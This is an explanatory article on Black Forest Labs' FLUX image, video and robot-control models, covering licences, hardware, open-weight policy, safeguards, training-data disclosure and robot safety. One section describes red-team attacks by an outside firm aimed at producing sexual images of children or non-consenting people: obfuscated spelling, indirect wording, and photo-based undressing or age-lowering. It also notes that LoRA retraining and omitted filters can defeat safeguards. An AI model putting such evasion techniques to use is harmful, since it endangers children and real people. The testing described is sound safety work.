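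A paid licence can also have conditions that Apache 2.0 does not. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, which cover "dev" models, require customers to report data such as how many images they generate. When the licence ends, customers must delete the model and anything they derived from it, including versions they adapted themselves.

Rules against harmful use also vary in how binding they are. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the model card for the small Apache model, lists forbidden uses such as fraud, harassment and sexual images of people who have not consented. But it also states that nothing in the card restricts the licence, so for this model the list is more a request than a contractual obligation, although the law still applies. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), which the company revised on the day it released FLUX 3 Video, is broader and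 extends to modified versions of its models.

### What hardware they need

The compressed version of Image Klein needs a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, which many gaming computers have. At full precision, the generator alone takes up 11.2 GB, and the prompt network and intermediate results need memory too.

The small FLUX.2 klein has about 8 GB of weights at 16-bit precision and needs around 13 GB of memory in total. With similar overhead, Image Klein would need about 16 GB at full precision. Speed depends heavily on the machine and the version. The base version, which is meant for further training, takes 44 seconds per image on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer.

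People who run Image Klein at home don't get all the software that accompanies it in the API. According to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), the documentation recommends a tool that expands short prompts into the kind of detailed descriptions the model was trained on. Without this tool, a short prompt may produce a worse picture than the company's ratings suggest.

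FLUX 3 Action needs more memory. Its weights take up 14 GB at 16-bit precision, and published figures for the total memory required range from Le Fil IA's 24 GB to NVIDIA's 69 GiB. Black Forest Labs measured the model's speed on an RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GB, so at least one version fits on that card and NVIDIA's figure cannot be a minimum. The card would be a small part of the cost of a factory robot.

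### Why release weights at all

In a speech to G7 leaders in June, Black Forest Labs' co-founder and CEO, Robin Rombach, argued that open models let businesses build their own AI systems "rather than renting them from a handful of companies". He also cited transparency, competition and strategic independence as reasons to support openness (Black Forest Labs, *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation*, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in openness, since open releases bring in paying customers.

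The FLUX 3 models provide some support for the transparency argument. NVIDIA and Positronic Robotics have published tests of FLUX 3 Action, while most of what is known about FLUX-mimic comes from its makers. Openness has also led to work that Black Forest Labs did not plan, such as ImageWAM, which turned a FLUX.2 image editor into a robot controller.

Open weights let researchers study and change the finished network, but researchers cannot repeat its training without the data. For FLUX.2 [dev], the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records "No data source list found" and describes the weights as gated, meaning users must accept conditions before downloading them.

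In the same speech, Rombach acknowledged that people can modify open models to produce "unlawful and deeply harmful content" and that such models are hard to withdraw. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) goes further, stating that nobody can withdraw every copy of a released model. If someone gets around the safeguards of FLUX 3 Video, the company can change the hosted model and ban the user. With Image Klein, it can fix the next version but not the copies already on people's computers.

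Convincing video with speech can do kinds of harm that a still image cannot, which is a reason to be more careful with FLUX 3 Dev than with Image Klein. Black Forest Labs has not said whether safety has anything to do with the delay. The company could equally be protecting sales of FLUX 3 Video.

### Safeguards before and after release

Black Forest Labs described its safeguards most fully in February, when FLUX.2 was its latest generation. The company filters several categories of nudity and pornography out of its training data, and removes known child sexual abuse material with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It then fine-tunes the model to suppress certain concepts, so that a request to undress the person in a photograph fails.

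Filtering is probably the harder of the two to undo, because a model that never learned from such pictures would have to be trained on them. But filtering is not sufficient because, as the company notes, a model can combine separately lawful features into an unlawful image.

Filtering also affects people with legitimate purposes, such as artists who draw nudes. *FLUX 3 Image Klein, malý cenzurovaný generativní model*, a short item on the Czech Linux site AbcLinuxu, calls it regrettable that Image Klein is "censored" because the company removed material from its training data.

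After release, the safeguards depend on who runs the model. Black Forest Labs filters for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm on its own service. It also supplies filters with its open models, and the licences for the most capable open models require people to use the filters. These filters are separate programs, so someone running a model at home can leave them out.

Images from the hosted service carry metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. But for its open models, the company provides links so that developers can add the metadata themselves. Metadata is also easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated media in a machine-readable way, but this is hard to enforce against an anonymous person with a downloaded model.

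### What Cinder's tests measured

Before releasing the five open FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to try to make them produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts on the FLUX models and on open models from other companies. Some prompts asked directly, while others used scrambled spelling, indirect language or a harmless-looking context. Attacks that started from a photograph asked the model to undress someone, make them look younger or merge several people into one scene. Human reviewers then judged the results.

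Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Its fine-tuning had reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% from earlier versions of the same models. The small klein models, which more people are likely to run at home, did best.

These are good results, but they are relative. The published chart shows each model's failure rate as a share of the rate for the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A rate one-tenth as high would mean failing on one prompt in 20 if Hunyuan had failed on half of them, or one in 1,000 if it had failed on 1%. The reductions of 77% to 98% also differ substantially, since the smallest leaves 23 of every 100 vulnerabilities and the largest leaves two.

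Cinder also did not test what happens when someone retrains the model. The usual method is a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that a person can train on a modest number of images and share as a separate file. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, but it says the evaluation could not measure this directly. It advertised LoRA training for Image Klein from the first day because customers want to teach the model their own products and styles, but people can use the same tools to try to remove the safeguards.

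A useful test would give a skilled person limited resources to retrain the model, say a day and one consumer graphics card, and then measure how many of Cinder's attacks succeed. If nearly all did, the tenfold advantage would mainly protect against casual misuse. That would still help, since most people who misuse a model are probably not skilled at retraining one.

The company says in its announcement that Cinder tested FLUX 3 Video for the same two kinds of sexual imagery, among other risks, across all the media the model supports. Cinder also evaluated both versions of Image Klein, according to movetheneedle.news. Neither source gives results. The FLUX.2 figures may not apply to FLUX 3, because it is a new model with new training data.

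Video also adds a risk of impersonation, which these two categories do not cover. FLUX 3 Video can continue real footage, including its dialogue, so it could make a real person appear to say things they never said. The company's February list of hosted filters does not mention impersonation, though it predates FLUX 3 Video and may not have been complete.

### The Grok episode

FLUX caused a controversy in August 2024, within weeks of the company's launch, when xAI used FLUX.1 to generate images in its chatbot Grok. People on X posted what movetheneedle.news calls a wave of "surreal, sometimes controversial images", including fake pictures of well-known politicians.

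xAI ran the service, so it could decide which requests to refuse. The episode was therefore a failure of moderation at least as much as of the model, and it did not require anyone to download weights. Black Forest Labs has since described more safeguards of its own, but Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft also build on its models. What their users can make depends partly on each company's filters, and on what Black Forest Labs demands in its contracts.

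### What is known about the training data

Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), last revised six weeks before the FLUX 3 launch, lists data bought privately from third parties, material from labelling services and paid contractors, data from people's use of the company's products, and synthetic data. The company says it filters for harmful and illegal content and minimises personal data.

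This probably describes the earlier image models better than FLUX 3, because it mentions only text and images and gives the size of the datasets as "billions of tokens". An hour of small-format video takes about 5.4 million tokens with the autoencoder in the Self-Flow paper, so the tens of millions of hours used for FLUX 3 would come to more than 50 trillion tokens.

Readers also can't tell much about consent from broad categories of training data. "Privately acquired" data could come from a film archive that owns all the rights, or from a seller who never asked the people in the videos for permission. The issue is larger for FLUX 3 than for an image model because FLUX 3's training data includes people's voices and movements as well as their faces.

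The EU's AI Act requires more detail from companies that offer general-purpose models there. They have to publish a summary of the training content, using a form with sections on public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers FLUX 3 and is dated 1 August, three days before the general release of FLUX 3 Video. The form lists sources, not individual works, so a photographer could not use it to find out whether a particular picture was in the data.

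### Robots are a separate safety problem

In July, Black Forest Labs promised "rigorous safety-testing" during early access before each general release, including that of FLUX 3 Action. But Cinder's tests cover the content of images and videos, not whether a robot might crush a part or hit a person's hand. A filter for sexual content also has no obvious equivalent for a robot's movements.

The factory tests do not settle this either. The BMW study counted a trial as a failure whether the robot gently dropped a foam cover or pushed a control unit hard enough to break it. A factory operator would need to know how often each happens and how much force the robot uses.

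Factories normally protect people with safeguards that work independently of the robot's controller, such as fences, sensors that stop the arm when someone comes close, and limits on speed and force. They would need the same safeguards with FLUX-mimic. With the settings in the BMW study, it can take about 0.63 seconds to respond to something new. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second, which is slow for an industrial robot, would travel about 16 centimetres in that time.

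Anyone can download FLUX 3 Action and connect it to a robot arm on a workbench, but they have to provide the emergency stop themselves. Audi and BMW have engineers who can install such equipment.
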